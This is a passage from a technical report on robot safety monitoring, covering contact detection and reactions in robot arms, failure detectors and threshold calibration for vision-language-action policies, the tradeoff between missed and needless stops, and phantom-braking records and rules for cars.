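| Observer, K = 100 | 22 N | 6 ms | 10 ms | 24 ms | 41 ms |
| Observer, K = 135 | 29 N | 6 ms | 10 ms | 25 ms | 47 ms |
| Observer, K = 200 | 43 N | 6 ms | 11 ms | – | – |
| Observer, K = 500 | 108 N | 6 ms | – | – | – |
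| With inertial sensor | 29 N | 3 ms | 6 ms | 17 ms | 39 ms |

Raising the gain from 20 to 100 improved collision detection. Above 100, the residual became noisier and needed such a high threshold that the observer began to miss contacts.

The last row shows a way around the problem. An inertial sensor on the platform measures acceleration and rotation, and the computer combines these readings with the joint angles to calculate the outside force directly, without the observer's lag. The sensor and its electronics cost less than €100. At the same 29 N threshold, detection was 17 to 50% faster than with the observer. For the clamped pylon, however, the best observer setting was only 2 ms slower, so most of the detection delay there probably came from the force building up gradually. This robot needs only one such sensor because the platform's motion determines the motion of the legs, whereas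 an ordinary arm generally needs several.

Light contact is hard to detect at any gain because a steady push below the threshold never triggers a halt. *CoPRE* (2026) addresses this on low-cost arms, where normal variation in motor torque can hide a weak touch. It calculates a contact score from the joint readings and commands and reports contact only when several consecutive scores reach a threshold.

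### What to do after a contact

Haddadin and colleagues divide the handling of a collision into seven phases, which they call the collision event pipeline. In the *pre-collision* phase the robot plans its path around people, but this can't always prevent contact because people move about ten times faster than a typical high-geared arm. *Detection* determines whether contact has occurred, *isolation* finds which part of the robot is in contact, and *identification* estimates the strength and direction of the force. Unlike those three phases, *classification* depends on the task, because it has to determine whether the contact was accidental or intended, light or severe, brief or lasting. The robot then carries out a *reaction*. In the *post-collision* phase it either resumes the task or abandons it, and the survey describes how to make this decision as still a relatively open problem.

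The survey describes stopping as the simplest reaction, and it requires knowing only whether contact has occurred. It also warns that a stopped robot may block or constrain the person it has touched. Suppose the mug arm presses somebody's hand against the shelf and stops 4 mm after first touching it. If the hand resists with 30 N per millimetre, the force at standstill is 120 N. If the arm then holds its position, whether with its motors or with locked brakes, it keeps applying that force and resists the person's attempts to push it away.

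The other reactions need more information or carry risks of their own. An arm that slows down hits less hard but keeps pressing. Retracting removes the pressure, provided the robot can determine which way to move and has room behind it. In what engineers call zero-g mode, the arm uses its motors only to cancel its own weight, so that a person can push it aside. This requires the person to have enough strength and a free hand, and the robot to have an accurate estimate of its load. An arm with an unexpectedly heavy load would sink, perhaps onto the person's hand. *IROS2022 collision experiment data* (2022) covers several such reflexes, including a stop that sets the arm's target to the position where it detected the contact. An arm that overshoots should then move back towards that position and relieve some of the pressure.

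### Collisions and clamping in SafePR

In *SafePR*, Mohammad, Habich and colleagues (2025) tested the whole sequence from detection to reaction on a parallel robot. Their momentum observer used a gain of 20 per second. Its force estimates were off by up to 5 N during a fast contact-free movement, so they set the detection threshold at 10 N. Once the estimated force passed the threshold, a neural network classified the contact as a collision or a clamping, and other software located it. After a collision, the robot moved the part that had been hit away from the contact. If a leg had clamped something between its two links, the robot opened the leg.

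The robot made 72 contacts with a fixed pylon at platform speeds of up to 1.5 m/s. It detected and ended each one in 25 to 275 ms. Sensors on the pylon measured the force, which always stayed below the limits in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people. For hands and arms, these limits are about 280 to 320 N in a brief collision and 140 to 160 N when the body part is trapped.

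This is strong evidence that a robot can detect contact and withdraw using only its built-in sensors, but weaker evidence that doing so would protect a trapped person. In one clamping test, which lasted about 300 ms, the force fell almost to zero after about 100 ms and then rose again. Mohammad and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that this brief drop in force would give a person time to pull free. According to a line fitted to their measurements, the force on a trapped hand would reach its 140 N limit at a robot speed of about 1 m/s. The 1.5 m/s in the main result therefore does not establish a safe speed where the robot could trap a hand. A pylon also differs from a hand in mass and stiffness.

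Classification was the least reliable step. The network recognised 80% of clamping cases and 85% of collisions, so it would treat one clamping case in five as a collision and might move the wrong part of the robot. As a safeguard, SafePR switches to zero-g mode if the estimated force passes a second, higher threshold, on the assumption that the first reaction is making things worse.

Retracting can itself be dangerous. In simulations without further precautions, one retreat ended with the robot's legs colliding. In another, the robot reached a pose in which its motors could no longer control the platform properly, and the motor torques rose sharply. SafePR therefore prioritizes avoiding these poses and collisions over moving away from the contact.

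### Whether the error comes before the harm

These detectors respond only after the robot has hit something, but contact doesn't always cause injury, so prediction error can still come before harm. *Requirements for safe robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes simulations in which a lightweight arm struck an unsupported person at 1 m/s with a blunt surface. Standard injury measures for the head and chest showed no significant injury. In a case like that, the residual can trigger a halt before continued pushing does any harm.

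A faster impact leaves much less time to react. In the survey's test, the arm struck the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s. The contact lasted about 10 ms, and the robot detected it about 5 ms after the force began to rise. Much of this delay was mechanical, because the arm's joints flex and the force takes time to reach the sensors. Stopping an arm takes far longer than the remaining 5 ms, so a halt could do little to soften the first blow. Low speed, light construction and padding have to do that instead. If the gripper holds a knife, the first contact the robot can detect may already be a cut.

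Contact detection is most useful when a person is trapped, since the force keeps rising while the arm pushes. Light arms need it too. *Requirements for safe robots* warns that even a low-inertia robot can be a serious threat if it slowly presses a person against something solid. But a slow squeeze is harder to detect quickly. In the SafePR tests, detection took longer when the contact force was lower, probably because the force also rose more slowly.

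Some harmful contacts produce no error. *Collision detection and safe reaction with the DLR-III lightweight manipulator arm* (De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2006) based detection on the robot's energy as well as its momentum. A force changes the robot's energy only if it acts along the direction of motion, so the energy monitor registered nothing when experimenters later pressed hard on an arm at right angles to its movement. It also missed forces on an arm at rest. The momentum observer can detect a push on a stationary arm, but it too misses forces in some directions. If the single-joint mug arm rests on someone's fingers, the fingers push straight up, which causes no torque about the vertical axis, so the residual stays at zero.

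The experiments therefore support a narrower premise, that an error often appears before the harm that further pushing would cause.

### Intended and accidental contact

The size of a residual doesn't show whether somebody pushed the robot on purpose. *SixthSense* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that estimates contact without touch sensors and stands up when a person pulls its arm. The robot also uses this estimate to warn of hazards. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the robot infers from the contact force how the person wants it to move. If robots like these halted at every large residual, they would stop whenever a person pushed or pulled them to give an instruction.

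Timing can help separate the two kinds of contact. The force of a collision usually builds up within milliseconds, while the force of a guiding hand may take several tenths of a second. Haddadin and colleagues suggest a high-pass filter, which keeps rapid changes in torque and removes slow ones. With a filter constant of 50 per second, a push that grows steadily to 5 N·m over half a second never produces an output above 0.2 N·m. A sudden push of 5 N·m initially passes in full.

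But a hand caught slowly between the arm and a shelf also produces a gradual rise, and a detector that relied on timing would mistake it for guidance. If the robot yields to guidance, the trapped person can push the arm away, but if it ignores slow forces and continues its task, it keeps squeezing. DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) describes an arm from the German aerospace centre that a user could push back and forth along its planned path, while the robot used the same torque estimate to detect collisions. Yielding in this way seems a good choice when the robot is unsure, because an arm pushed backwards retraces a path it has just travelled, which is probably still clear.

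A robot can also wait for more evidence before it registers a contact. *TATIC* (2026), which interprets pushes as corrections to the robot's movement, registers a contact only after the residual has stayed above the threshold for several consecutive samples. This filters out brief spikes but delays detection. Knowing what the robot has touched may also help. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) uses joint readings to distinguish people from objects, though it cites earlier work suggesting that soft objects are particularly hard to tell apart. The robot might therefore confuse a soft workpiece with a hand.

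The task can also indicate when to expect contact. When a person takes the 0.6 kg mug from the gripper, the arm loses about 6 N of load. If the arm's model doesn't include the handover, this change shows up as a residual, and an arm that halts at 5 N would halt at every successful delivery. Engineers can have the model predict the change, or they can allow a larger residual for those few seconds. With the larger allowance, though, the arm also wouldn't stop for an accidental knock of the same strength.

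## Detecting when a learned policy is going wrong

If the gripper misses the mug's handle and closes on air, it still moves as the laws of motion predict, so the momentum observer's residual stays near zero and the arm continues to the coaster without the mug. To detect this failure, the robot would need to predict how the task should go as well as how its joints should move, and many learned policies don't make predictions about the task.

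### What a VLA does not predict

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Told to put the mug on the coaster, it outputs positions for the gripper. It doesn't predict what the camera should show once the gripper gets there, so a monitor has no prediction to compare with the next image.

The network also issues its commands in batches, called *action chunks*. The robot carries out the first few actions in a chunk, and the network then computes a new chunk from fresh images. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested a VLA called π0 that computed 50 actions at a time, of which the robot carried out five. A monitor that reads the network can raise an alarm only when a new chunk arrives, even if the robot starts to fail before then.

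Vision-language-action models (VLAs) fail often enough to need monitoring. *SAFE* (2025) reports success rates of up to 80 to 90% on tasks they were trained on, but only 30 to 60% on new ones.

### Chunks that disagree

Successive chunks of actions overlap, because the robot discards the end of each chunk when the next one arrives. If the policy is working well, the discarded actions usually resemble the ones that replace them. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) turns the disagreement into a score. Suppose the old chunk puts the gripper at 30, 32 and 34 cm over the next three steps, and the new chunk puts it at 30, 29 and 28 cm. The gaps are 0, 3 and 6 cm, which average 3 cm. Dividing that by the 2 cm the new chunk covers in those steps gives a score of 1.5. In a fast sweep covering 20 cm, the same average gap would score only 0.15, because a 3 cm difference matters less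 in a fast sweep than in a slow, precise movement.

A policy may also change course for a good reason, for instance to go round the other side of an obstacle. Seligmann and colleagues therefore smooth the score, giving each new value a weight of 10% and the previous smoothed score 90%. This delays the alarm, because even after ten equally bad chunks in a row, the smoothed score reaches only about 65% of the raw one.

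This detector works best when a failing robot makes rapid, jerky movements. Because it compares the policy only with itself, it can miss a robot that keeps repeating the same failing grasp or smoothly carries out the wrong instruction.

### Observations unlike the training data

Another approach is to measure how unusual the robot's situation is compared with its training data. VLA-FAIL does this with the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from image to action. For a single activation, the method would amount to squaring the scaled error z from earlier, with the training average as the prediction. With many activations, it also accounts for how they vary together. If two activations normally rise together, it is unusual for one to rise while the other falls, even if each value is ordinary by itself. The resulting measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

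Some detectors measure novelty rather than surprise, and a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar situation. *SAFE* tested a related detector that compares the distance to earlier successful runs with the distance to earlier failed ones. The test measured how often a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50%. In simulation, the detector averaged 80% on tasks it had trained on and 67% on new ones. It had probably learned, in part, what the training tasks looked like.

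### A classifier on the activations

SAFE's own detector is a small neural network that learns to recognise failure from the VLA's activations. Each robot run it trains on is labelled only as a success or a failure. In one version, the network scores each moment separately for signs of failure and adds up the scores over the run. The detector takes less than a millisecond to run.

Much of the testing used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks in simulation, with 50 runs per task and three tasks held back. The better version of the detector averaged 78% on new tasks across all the simulations, against 74% for the best alternative. The real-robot test used 13 tasks with 30 successful and 30 failed runs each, and no method did better than 64% on new tasks. *SAFE* suggests that the failures on the real robot were more varied.

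In the LIBERO simulations, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failing run continues to the time limit. A detector that only measured elapsed time would therefore have looked perfect. To prevent this, *SAFE* compared all runs of a task after the same amount of time.

A single label for a whole run also hides which parts went well. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up a carrot correctly and then fails to put it in the bowl. A classifier that treats every moment of this run as a failure learns that the good grasp was a failure too. Ma and colleagues had people watch 500 simulated runs for each of three VLAs and mark when the robot first clearly went off course. To limit the labelling needed for training, they first trained a detector on chunk disagreement and the size of the movements. They then used human marks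 for only 15% of the runs from the training tasks, choosing those on which the detector was least certain.

On seven new tasks with π0, this method scored 82% at telling failed runs from successful ones, compared with 68% for the SAFE classifier. Its score for telling bad moments from good ones was 91%, up from 77%. With OpenVLA, another VLA, the same method scored between 50 and 56% on whole runs, close to guessing. OpenVLA issues one action at a time, so it has no overlapping chunks to compare. Park and colleagues train the classifier without marking moments. They train it to score the worst moment of a failed run higher than the worst moment of a successful one.

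### Errors of a world model

A *world model* can supply the prediction that a VLA lacks. It is a learned model that predicts what the robot will sense next, given its actions. *EWAM* (Zhou and Miao, 2026) starts from a network that predicts the next state of the scene along with the next action chunk. After the robot moves, the system measures the distance between the predicted and observed states. This distance is a prediction error in the sense used throughout this report, but for the whole scene rather than a force at the wrist.

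EWAM combines this error with a check of the proposed movement against a separate model of the dynamics. It also estimates the risk of a collision, an empty grasp, a misperceived scene and excessive force. If the overall anomaly score is below 0.3, the robot carries on. From 0.3 up to 0.7 it replans more cautiously, and from 0.7 it goes back towards a stable state stored in memory. EWAM also uses a moving anomaly threshold, with a base value of 0.65. A moving threshold can allow for phases of a task in which errors are normally larger, but if it rises whenever recent errors have been large, it will also rise as a fault slowly worsens.

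In a simulated test, EWAM and the original network both put a banana in a bowl every time. EWAM took 9.3 seconds, compared with 25.6 for the original network, and had 2.2 faults per run, compared with 13.5. This is a large improvement, but Zhou and Miao had also added a memory of past runs and a network that corrects actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error trigger. Going back is also easier in simulation, because a real arm can return to an earlier pose without undoing what it did to its surroundings, such as spilling coffee.

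There is some direct evidence that prediction error isn't the best signal of task failure. Seligmann and colleagues compared VLA-FAIL with RAPT, which predicts the robot's own position readings and was designed for walking robots. On four real tasks, they scored how well each detector found failures while avoiding false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. VLA-FAIL averaged 0.94 with one VLA and 0.77 with another, while RAPT averaged 0.85 and 0.71. RAPT received only the gripper's position and whether it was open, so a detector that predicted the whole scene might do better. Seligmann and colleagues consider predictions involving camera images computationally demanding and noisy.

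A world model can also help before the robot moves. *REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to estimate from camera images how likely the run is to fail. A second network predicts how the first one's internal summary of the scene will change if the robot carries out the proposed chunk of actions. The monitor raises an alarm if either the present risk or the predicted risk is too high. This is closer to halting on predicted harm than to halting on surprise, because the alarm doesn't depend on a prediction turning out wrong. The monitor predicts task failure, though, rather than harm.

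### Setting the threshold from successful runs

All these detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the robot stops. The usual method is *conformal calibration*, which sets the threshold using scores from successful runs. It doesn't assume the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

Suppose the mug arm has made nine successful deliveries. An engineer notes the highest score in each and sorts them:

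0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, 0.27, 0.30, 0.35, 0.61

If the next successful delivery is like these nine, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It has a one in ten chance of being the highest of all. A threshold of 0.61 therefore gives at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. An engineer who can accept 20% may use 0.35. In general, with n successful runs and an accepted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest of the peak scores, where

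k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

A rate of 5% requires at least 19 runs. With fewer, k is larger than n and no threshold is high enough to give the guarantee.

Because each run contributes its peak, the 10% risk of a false alarm applies to a whole delivery, however many readings it contains. With a threshold on single readings, such as z = 3, the risk grows with every reading.

The method relies on the runs being *exchangeable*, meaning every order of the old runs and the new one is equally likely. If they are, the chance that a new successful run triggers an alarm is at most α. This chance is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 20 runs and the highest peak as the threshold, the average false-alarm rate is at most 1/21, or about 4.8%, but roughly one in eight such thresholds has a true false-alarm rate above 10%.

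The guarantee does not cover how many failures the detector catches. A detector that produced random scores would also satisfy it, but would detect only about 5% of failures at the 5% setting. An alarm at that setting also does not mean that failure is 95% certain, although *SAFE* describes it as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence 1−α". Suppose 50 of 1,000 deliveries fail and the detector catches 40 of them. If it also raises false alarms on 5% of the 950 successful deliveries, or about 48, more than half of its alarms are false.

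SAFE's threshold varies during a run because even successful runs can score higher at some stages than others. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because some of their runs differ greatly in length. They calibrated VLA-FAIL on 20 successful runs for each task and VLA, setting each threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. The system raises an alarm if either chunk disagreement or distance from the training data crosses its threshold, so its expected false-alarm rate could reach about 10%. The table shows the results for five real tasks and two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5. The false-alarm columns give the percentage of successful runs that triggered an alarm.

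| Task | Failures detected, X-VLA | False alarms, X-VLA | Failures detected, π0.5 | False alarms, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

With 20 runs and a 5% setting, the formula sets the threshold at the highest peak, so one odd run can determine it. Seligmann and colleagues warn that such a run can make the system miss many failures, which may explain why it detected only a third of them in the mixer task with π0.5. The 33% false-alarm rate in the drawer task is harder to explain, since an unlucky draw of 20 runs would seldom produce one that high. Some other false-alarm figures mean very little. In Stack T, for example, X-VLA succeeded so rarely that only about one successful run was left for testing after calibration.

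### When the conditions change

Suppose the engineer calibrated the mug arm in the morning, and low afternoon sun across the table then adds 0.2 to every score. With the threshold at 0.35, seven of the nine successful deliveries would trigger an alarm, instead of the one in five the engineer had accepted. A change that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because the robot would miss failures without any sign that the threshold was wrong.

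*SAFE* had this problem because it calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones. The false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen rate on two benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare the detector for such changes. They add objects to the scene or reword the instruction without changing the task, and run the policy again. They use these altered runs both to train a SAFE-type classifier on how failure looks under varied conditions and to set the threshold.

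The tests used a real arm with new objects, clutter, different lighting and other changes. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over a wide range of thresholds, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST, a related VLA. But raising an alarm on every π0 run would have scored higher, at 0.73. That is partly because more than half of the runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs that were correctly left alone. Even so, a stop gate with the π0 detector would either miss many failures or stop many good runs.

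Adding more kinds of altered runs doesn't necessarily help. In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues found that pooling all the changes they had devised generally worked less well than using only extra objects and reworded instructions. The method also doesn't restore the formal guarantee, because that would require the robot's runs in use to be exchangeable with the altered mixture, which nobody can arrange for conditions they haven't thought of.

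### How early the alarm comes

An alarm is more useful if it comes while the robot can still avoid the failure. Liu and colleagues measured the average time of the first alarm in failed runs as a percentage of the run's length, counting a missed failure as 100%. On LIBERO-10 with OpenVLA, this average was 33% for their monitor and 64% for a SAFE classifier. Their monitor also had higher accuracy, measured as the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs left alone, at 77% against 69%. With π0 the two performed similarly, with accuracy of about 87% for each and average alarm times of 40% and 38%.

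Alarm times mean little without accuracy figures. Another method in the same test raised its alarms only 16% of the way through π0's failed runs, but its accuracy was 53%, hardly better than guessing. The next section covers this tradeoff between speed and false alarms.

Ma and colleagues compared the alarms with the moments that people had marked. At its most accurate threshold, their detector raised the alarm, on average, before the robot visibly went off course. Some of these early alarms were probably real warnings, since the activations can change before the movement does. Others may have been false alarms in runs that later failed for another reason.

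Even the good results are slow compared with contact detection. A detection 33% of the way through a 30-second delivery comes 10 seconds in, whereas a momentum observer can respond to a collision within a few hundredths of a second. A failure detector can cut a failing run short, but it can't replace contact detection.

### Failing at the task and causing harm

The labels behind these results record whether the robot completed its task, not whether it did so safely. One of SAFE's real-robot tasks was to pick up a knife and put it on a plate. A run counts as successful if the knife ends up on the plate, however close the blade came to somebody's hand. A classifier trained on such labels is therefore not trained to give near misses a high failure score.

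Failures are often harmless, too. Ma and colleagues count a moment as a failure once the robot no longer makes meaningful progress. In their simulations, OpenVLA often froze. Halting a robot that has already stopped adds nothing, although the alarm could still be used to call for help. π0 tended to repeat a grasp that kept missing, which mostly wastes time. π0-FAST more often swung its arm about, and halting it could well prevent an injury.

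A detector that finds 90% of task failures could therefore find most dangerous situations or very few. To measure its value for safety, researchers would need to label runs by collisions, excessive force or near misses with people. Simulation is the obvious place to collect the worst of these, but SAFE's results dropped on a real arm, so such a detector may not transfer well. Seligmann and colleagues say that VLA-FAIL gives no formal safety guarantee and that a robot working around people can't rely on it alone.

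### Starting without being asked

A policy can also be dangerous when it has been given no task. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained VLA policies an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen where the robot could carry out ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each policy started from the same 200 arrangements of the kitchen. All six moved in every run, and five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5 to 94% of runs, depending on the policy.

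The training data may explain this. Every demonstration pairs an instruction with a movement, and some engineers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The policy therefore never sees an example where the right response is to do nothing. A real robot could easily receive an empty or meaningless instruction, for instance when its speech recognition fails or picks up a nearby conversation.

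The detectors described above might well miss this because nothing surprising happens. The stove is on, but the scene is familiar, successive chunks can agree with each other, and a world model could predict the whole movement correctly.

Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. One was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction, which stopped none of the six policies. Another was to train one policy on extra examples in which it should hold still, which worked better. That policy then completed no tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, but only one of three training attempts reliably kept the arm in place.

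The most successful remedy was a gate that acts once, before the robot starts. The policy computes two action chunks from the same image and random numbers, one with the real instruction and one with an empty one. If the two chunks are nearly the same, the instruction has made no difference, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole run. If they differ by more than a threshold, the robot may start. Jang and colleagues set each policy's threshold according to how much its output varies by chance. The gate held the robot still on empty and meaningless instructions with five of the six policies.

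However, an impossible instruction can still change the chunk. On two versions of GR00T, a robot model from NVIDIA, impossible instructions still led the ungated robot to complete some other task in 61 to 73% of runs. The gate would probably let many such instructions through. It could also block valid instructions. If a person asks for the task that the policy performs by default, the two chunks may be almost identical, and the robot would stay still.

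## Missed stops, needless stops and delay

A *needless stop* is a halt when carrying on would have been harmless, such as when the start-up gate holds the mug arm still after somebody has asked for coffee. A *missed stop* is the opposite mistake, such as when the arm sets off and strikes someone's hand. Lowering a threshold causes more needless stops and raising it causes more missed ones, so the right setting depends on how bad each mistake is.

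### When a stop is worth it

Let p be the probability that carrying on causes harm, C_harm the cost of that harm, and C_stop the cost of a needless stop. Assume for now that stopping always prevents the harm. The expected cost of carrying on is p·C_harm. Stopping costs something only if it was needless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_stop. The robot should stop when this is the smaller of the two, which gives

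p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_harm)

If an injury is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the arm should halt when the probability that something is wrong exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore halt even when there is a 99.8% chance that nothing is wrong.

Some stops come too late to help much. If stopping prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the threshold becomes C_stop / (C_stop + e·C_harm). With e = 0.1 it rises to about 1%, and with e = 0 the robot should never stop. The formula leaves out harm caused by stopping, such as when a walking robot falls over.

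This rule uses the probability of harm. To calculate that from a prediction error, the robot also needs estimates of how often noise produces an error that large and how often real danger does.

### How often noise stops the arm

Suppose the mug arm's wrist sensor takes 1,000 readings a second, with the same normal spread σ of 0.5 N as before. If the noise follows a bell curve and the readings are independent, about 0.0063% of them fall more than 4σ from the prediction in either direction. That means a needless stop about every 16 seconds.

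| Threshold | Force | Average time between needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 1.5 N | 0.4 seconds |
| 4σ | 2.0 N | 16 seconds |
| 5σ | 2.5 N | 29 minutes |
| 6σ | 3.0 N | 6 days |

Raising the arm's threshold from 2 N to 3 N reduces needless stops from one every 16 seconds to one every six days, but the arm then responds much more slowly to gentle pushes. A steady push of 0.5 N, perhaps from a snagged sleeve, crosses either threshold only when noise adds enough force to it. This takes 0.7 seconds on average at 2 N and almost an hour at 3 N.

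Real readings are seldom independent. Sloshing coffee, for example, pushes the sensor the same way for many readings in a row. The share of readings beyond the threshold stays the same, but they come in clusters. If an average cluster contains ten of them, the arm halts a tenth as often, or about every 160 seconds at 4σ. Requiring three readings in a row beyond 3σ before halting would reduce needless stops from 2.7 a second to one every 14 hours if the readings were independent, but it does little when sloshing produces ten in a row.

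Errors can also recur in the same place. vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026) reproduces a Honda owner's complaint to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, that the car brakes suddenly at two bridges where a dark shadow lies across the road. A false-alarm rate averaged over all roads is of little use to someone who commutes under one of those bridges.

Noise with *heavy tails* produces extreme readings much more often than a bell curve with the same σ. Suppose one reading in a million is an electrical glitch that registers as 10 N. The arm with the 3 N threshold then halts needlessly about every 17 minutes instead of every six days. The glitches barely change σ, so an engineer who measured only the spread would miss them. Waiting for another large reading before halting does help here, provided the glitches are isolated.

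Conformal calibration avoids the bell-curve assumption, but showing that needless stops are rare still takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that they happen less than once every six days on average, an engineer would have to run the arm for about 18 days without a needless stop.

### When danger is rare

When one delivery in 20 failed, more than half of the failure detector's alarms were false. With rarer dangers, nearly every stop can be needless. Suppose one movement in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector stops the arm on 95% of dangerous movements and 1% of harmless ones. In a million movements, it would stop the arm on 95 of the 100 dangerous movements and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of the stops would be justified.

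Catching all 100 dangerous movements would raise that share only to 1%. Halving the false-alarm rate would almost double it, to 1.9%.

If a needless stop costs 1 and a missed stop costs 1,000, the arm should still obey this detector, because the 0.9% chance that an alarm is real is well above the 0.1% threshold. The needless stops cost 9,999 in total, and the detector prevents harm worth 95,000. So a stop gate can be well designed even if most of its alarms are false. But if each needless stop cost 20 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 2%, and the arm would do better to ignore the detector.

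### Gathering evidence over time

A robot can detect a weak push without many false alarms if it combines several readings. A *cumulative-sum test* keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes with each reading:

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5)

The arm halts when S exceeds a limit h. For example, readings of z = 1.4, 0.2 and 1.9 take S to 0.9, 0.6 and 2.0. When nothing is touching the arm, z averages zero and the subtraction keeps lowering S. A steady 0.5 N push raises the average z to 1, so S climbs by about 0.5 per reading. If the noise follows a bell curve, z − 0.5 is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the reading is with this push than without it, so S adds up the evidence for a push. A separate total covers pushes in the opposite direction.

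The table gives approximate results for independent readings, with the mug moving at 0.5 m/s.

| Limit h | Time between needless stops | Delay in detecting a 0.5 N push | Distance the mug travels meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 16 seconds | 17 ms | 9 mm |
| 13 | 24 minutes | 26 ms | 13 mm |
| 19 | 6.6 days | 38 ms | 19 mm |

The delay grows in proportion to h, but the time between needless stops grows exponentially. If the arm waits another 21 ms, during which it travels about 1 cm, needless stops fall from one every 16 seconds to less than one every six days. A threshold on single readings with the same rate of needless stops would take almost an hour to detect the same push.

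This is a very good trade for a sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second, but a much worse one for a camera. If a monitor scores 30 images a second, and each score is as noisy and carries as little evidence as a sensor reading, it needs about 31 images to match a rate of one needless stop every six days. That takes about a second, during which the mug travels half a metre.

The test can also be slightly slower to detect a hard push. At 5 N, z is about 10 and S needs two or three readings to pass 19, whereas a single-reading threshold triggers on the first. An engineer can run both. Correlated noise remains a problem, since a long slosh raises S just as a real push does.

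### Phantom braking

Cars provide the best public record of the problems that needless stops cause. Drivers call it *phantom braking* when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, which it closed in June 2026 without requiring any action. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many said this happened on sunny roads with shadows. The complaints concerned cruise control and Tesla's driving-assistance features, which are separate from the cars' automatic emergency braking. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the investigators identified no collisions.

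Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software changes in early 2022, but complaints also rose and fell with publicity, so the counts don't measure how often the cars braked. NHTSA closed the case, citing a "low demonstrated hazard", but said that closing it did not rule out a defect.

Needless emergency braking in Hondas has a worse record. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation of the CR-V and Accord in 2024, it had received 1,294 complaints. Across these and other reports, it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to the problem. Honda suggested, based on its analysis, that some customers misunderstood the system's limits, while many owners said that dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had called it normal. In a separate Honda investigation upgraded in 2025, NHTSA reviewed 475 reports, three alleging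 a crash and two an injury.

The difference between Tesla and the first Honda case may come from the strength of the braking. Emergency braking is designed to be hard, and a driver has little time to override it. If so, a gate that slows the robot on weak evidence and stops it only on strong evidence would make mostly minor mistakes. But these cases rest on complaints and allegations, which don't allow a fair comparison of crash rates.

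### Rules against needless braking

The US rule on automatic emergency braking limits both missed and needless braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrian dummies in a series of tests. In two further tests, the car has no reason to brake. It drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 m apart. In both, the system must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration to whatever the driver's braking produces.

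These tests would catch a car that always brakes for metal plates, but they are weak evidence of how often a car brakes needlessly in traffic. They take place in daylight on a dry track, and neither involves a bridge's shadow. The limit also permits some noticeable braking. A slowdown of 10 mph over three seconds, the mildest typical of the Tesla complaints, is only about 0.15 g.

The requirements are due to apply to most new cars from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move this to September 2031 and asked for data on false braking and its risks (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The agency's administrator said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, so missed stops are part of the reason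 for the delay.

Carmakers and safety groups disagree about whether missed stops or needless stops deserve more weight. The head of the carmakers' association said FMVSS 127, the US rule on automatic emergency braking, would "endlessly" frustrate drivers, and the association challenged it in court (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. One safety group calls the proposed extension of the compliance deadline an unnecessary delay that endangers road users (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

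### People who stop trusting the alarm

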